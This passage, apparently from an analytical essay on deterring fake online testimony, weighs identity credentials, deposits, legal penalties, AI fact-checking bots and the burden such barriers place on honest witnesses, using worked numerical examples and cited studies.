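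People can rent out or sell their credentials too. Porcelli reports that members of Idena, a network that tested whether its users were human, rented their keys to people who controlled many accounts. *SoK* (2023), a survey of identity systems, mentions a reported black market in identities from World, then called Worldcoin. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a credential's guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share it. The rental price then becomes part of the cost of lying, like the commission on a fake purchase. That price may be low, because the people most willing to rent out an identity are probably those who most need the money.

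Porcelli would avoid a new sign-up system by building on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer residents for free. A person would show the wallet to one issuer, receive a limited number of anonymous tokens and use one at each site. The design still needs an issuer willing to run it and wallets that limit each person to one pseudonym with that issuer.

### How large should a deposit be?

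A site could require each source to leave a deposit and keep it if the post turns out to be false. Suppose a fake earns a liar 2 if it survives, and the site catches 25% of fakes. With a deposit of D, the liar can expect

0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × D,

which is negative once D is above 6. An honest source gains only 0.5 from posting, and the site wrongly penalises 2% of true posts. The honest source can expect

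0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × D,

which stays positive up to a deposit of 24.5. Any deposit between 6 and 24.5 therefore deters the liar and keeps the honest source.

If the site catches only 5% of fakes, the deposit has to exceed 38. Honest sources leave at 24.5, so no workable level remains. In general, if the site catches a share c of fakes and wrongly penalises a share w of true posts, while a surviving fake earns g and an honest post earns h, a workable deposit satisfies

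g(1 − c)/c < D < h(1 − w)/w.

| Share of fakes caught | Workable deposits if 2% of true posts are penalised | Workable deposits if 10% of true posts are penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 to 24.5 | 0.2 to 4.5 |
| 50% | 2 to 24.5 | 2 to 4.5 |
| 25% | 6 to 24.5 | None |
| 10% | 18 to 24.5 | None |
| 5% | None | None |

Rejecting honest testimony can do as much damage as accepting fakes. Deposits work well for claims that someone can easily check, such as whether a bridge was closed. They work poorly for a video of police violence, because the police may dispute it and whoever judges the case may side with them. If the judge wrongly rejects one true video in five, honest witnesses won't risk a deposit of more than 2.

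A deposit also needs a judge whom both sides accept. Friedman and Resnick preferred plain entry fees for this reason, but they found that fees fail when some people are much richer than others. In their example, a rich player cares about money a hundredth as much as a poor one. With the payoffs they use, a fee must reach 100 to stop a rich player from cheating and buying new names, but a poor player's whole membership is worth only 10, so the fee would also shut out honest poor players.

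A deposit excludes fewer people than a fee of the same size because honest sources get it back. It still excludes anyone who can't spare the money in the meantime. If everyone pays the same deposit, it is a heavy risk for a cleaner but a trivial one for a government running a propaganda campaign.

### Fines and lawsuits

The law can threaten a much larger loss without requiring money upfront. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has let US regulators seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from businesses that knowingly write, buy or sell fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. A $50,000 penalty is a deterrent to a fake review that earns $10, even if regulators punish only one in 5,000.

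That calculation works for a business with an address and assets, but not for an anonymous account abroad or someone who couldn't pay. The US rule also doesn't make a site liable merely for hosting other people's reviews, but since April 2025 British law has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. Regulators can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. This puts the duty on companies that regulators can find, though it also gives those companies a reason to delete honest reviews that look doubtful. Most of the review studies described earlier use data from before these rules, so they can't show whether the rules work.

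Legal threats can silence honest people as well, because a restaurant owner can sue over a true review. A customer who sees a one-in-1,000 chance of spending $20,000 on a defence faces an expected cost of $20, which is probably more than posting the review is worth to them. Many US states let courts dismiss such suits early, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### Asking an AI whether it's true

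Readers increasingly use chatbots to check what they read. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted about 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to the Grok and Perplexity bots between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed only about half the time and strongly disagreed about one time in seven. On a small sample, the bots agreed with professional fact-checkers 55% and 58% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 64% of the time. The bots' verdicts changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do.

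Persuasive verdicts do harm when they are wrong. In an experiment that Matthew DeVerna and colleagues published in 2024, an early version of ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but its verdicts didn't make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false ones more when it said it was unsure. Current models are far more capable, but they still depend on what they can find, and liars can publish material for them to find. The ratings company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated false news claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The chatbots had stopped declining to answer and had started searching the web, including propaganda sites.

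Like content credentials, AI checking helps most where people have already stopped believing reports. In the bridge example, suppose an AI rejects 90% of false reports and mistakenly rejects 10% of true ones. With 90 honest reports and 10 false ones, drivers who follow its advice save 795 minutes in total instead of 750. With the same 90 honest reports and 60 false ones, they save 720 minutes instead of nothing.

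But liars can respond by posting more. Once they post 540 false reports, 54 get past the checker alongside 81 true ones, and the channel is worthless again. At a cent per fake, this costs them $5.40. A checker that only deletes fakes therefore has to be almost perfect when fakes are almost free. The same checker is much more effective if liars also lose a deposit when they are caught. At a 90% catch rate, the deposit in the earlier example falls from 6 to about 0.2, which far more honest people could afford.

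How well checking keeps up with faking depends on the claim. An AI can compare a quotation with a published transcript in seconds, and reports of software flaws that come with a working demonstration have also become much easier to check. A false account of an unrecorded conversation takes almost no effort to write, but checking it still means finding someone who was there, and AI does little to help with that. Incomplete checks can even backfire, as in Vaccari's example of the longer work trial that left employers knowing less.

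Checking benefits from scale because a single check can serve every reader. If verifying a video costs $50 and a million people watch it, the cost is a two-hundredth of a cent per viewer. A restaurant review with 30 readers wouldn't justify the same expense.

### Who pays for the protection

Even a mild barrier drives away honest contributors. Community Data Science Collective's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* describes research by Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw on 136 wikis that suddenly began requiring people to log in before editing. The change deterred much of the vandalism, but most of the contributions it deterred were good. Some would have come from people who already had accounts. Editing a wiki isn't testimony, but an iris scan or a deposit is a much bigger demand than an account.

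South Korea required people to verify their legal identity before posting on large websites, and the sites had to keep the records. Commenting declined, but the evidence for a large drop in malicious posts was unconvincing. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because it burdened anonymous speech and created a risk of leaks.

Personhood credentials are designed to avoid that danger, and they are better for a dissident than handing over a passport. But they still pose a problem for someone with one dangerous thing to say. A nurse who can have only one pseudonym on a site has to report wrongdoing at her hospital under the name she has used for years to post about her shifts, her town and her children, and those posts could identify her. A new account would hide her better, but these systems lead readers to distrust new accounts.

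For routine reviews, the trade-off seems worthwhile. Providing proof of purchase takes a real customer almost no effort, and a diner who can't do so loses little if readers discount the review. For rare testimony about powerful people, the same rules would exclude many of the sources readers most need to hear. Those witnesses need someone to check their evidence without requiring a track record, a credential or money. A newsroom or human rights group can compare a video with other footage of the same street, speak to the person who filmed it and publish it under the organisation's own name. This protects the witness's identity and puts the organisation's reputation at risk instead, but it takes trained people hours for each video.
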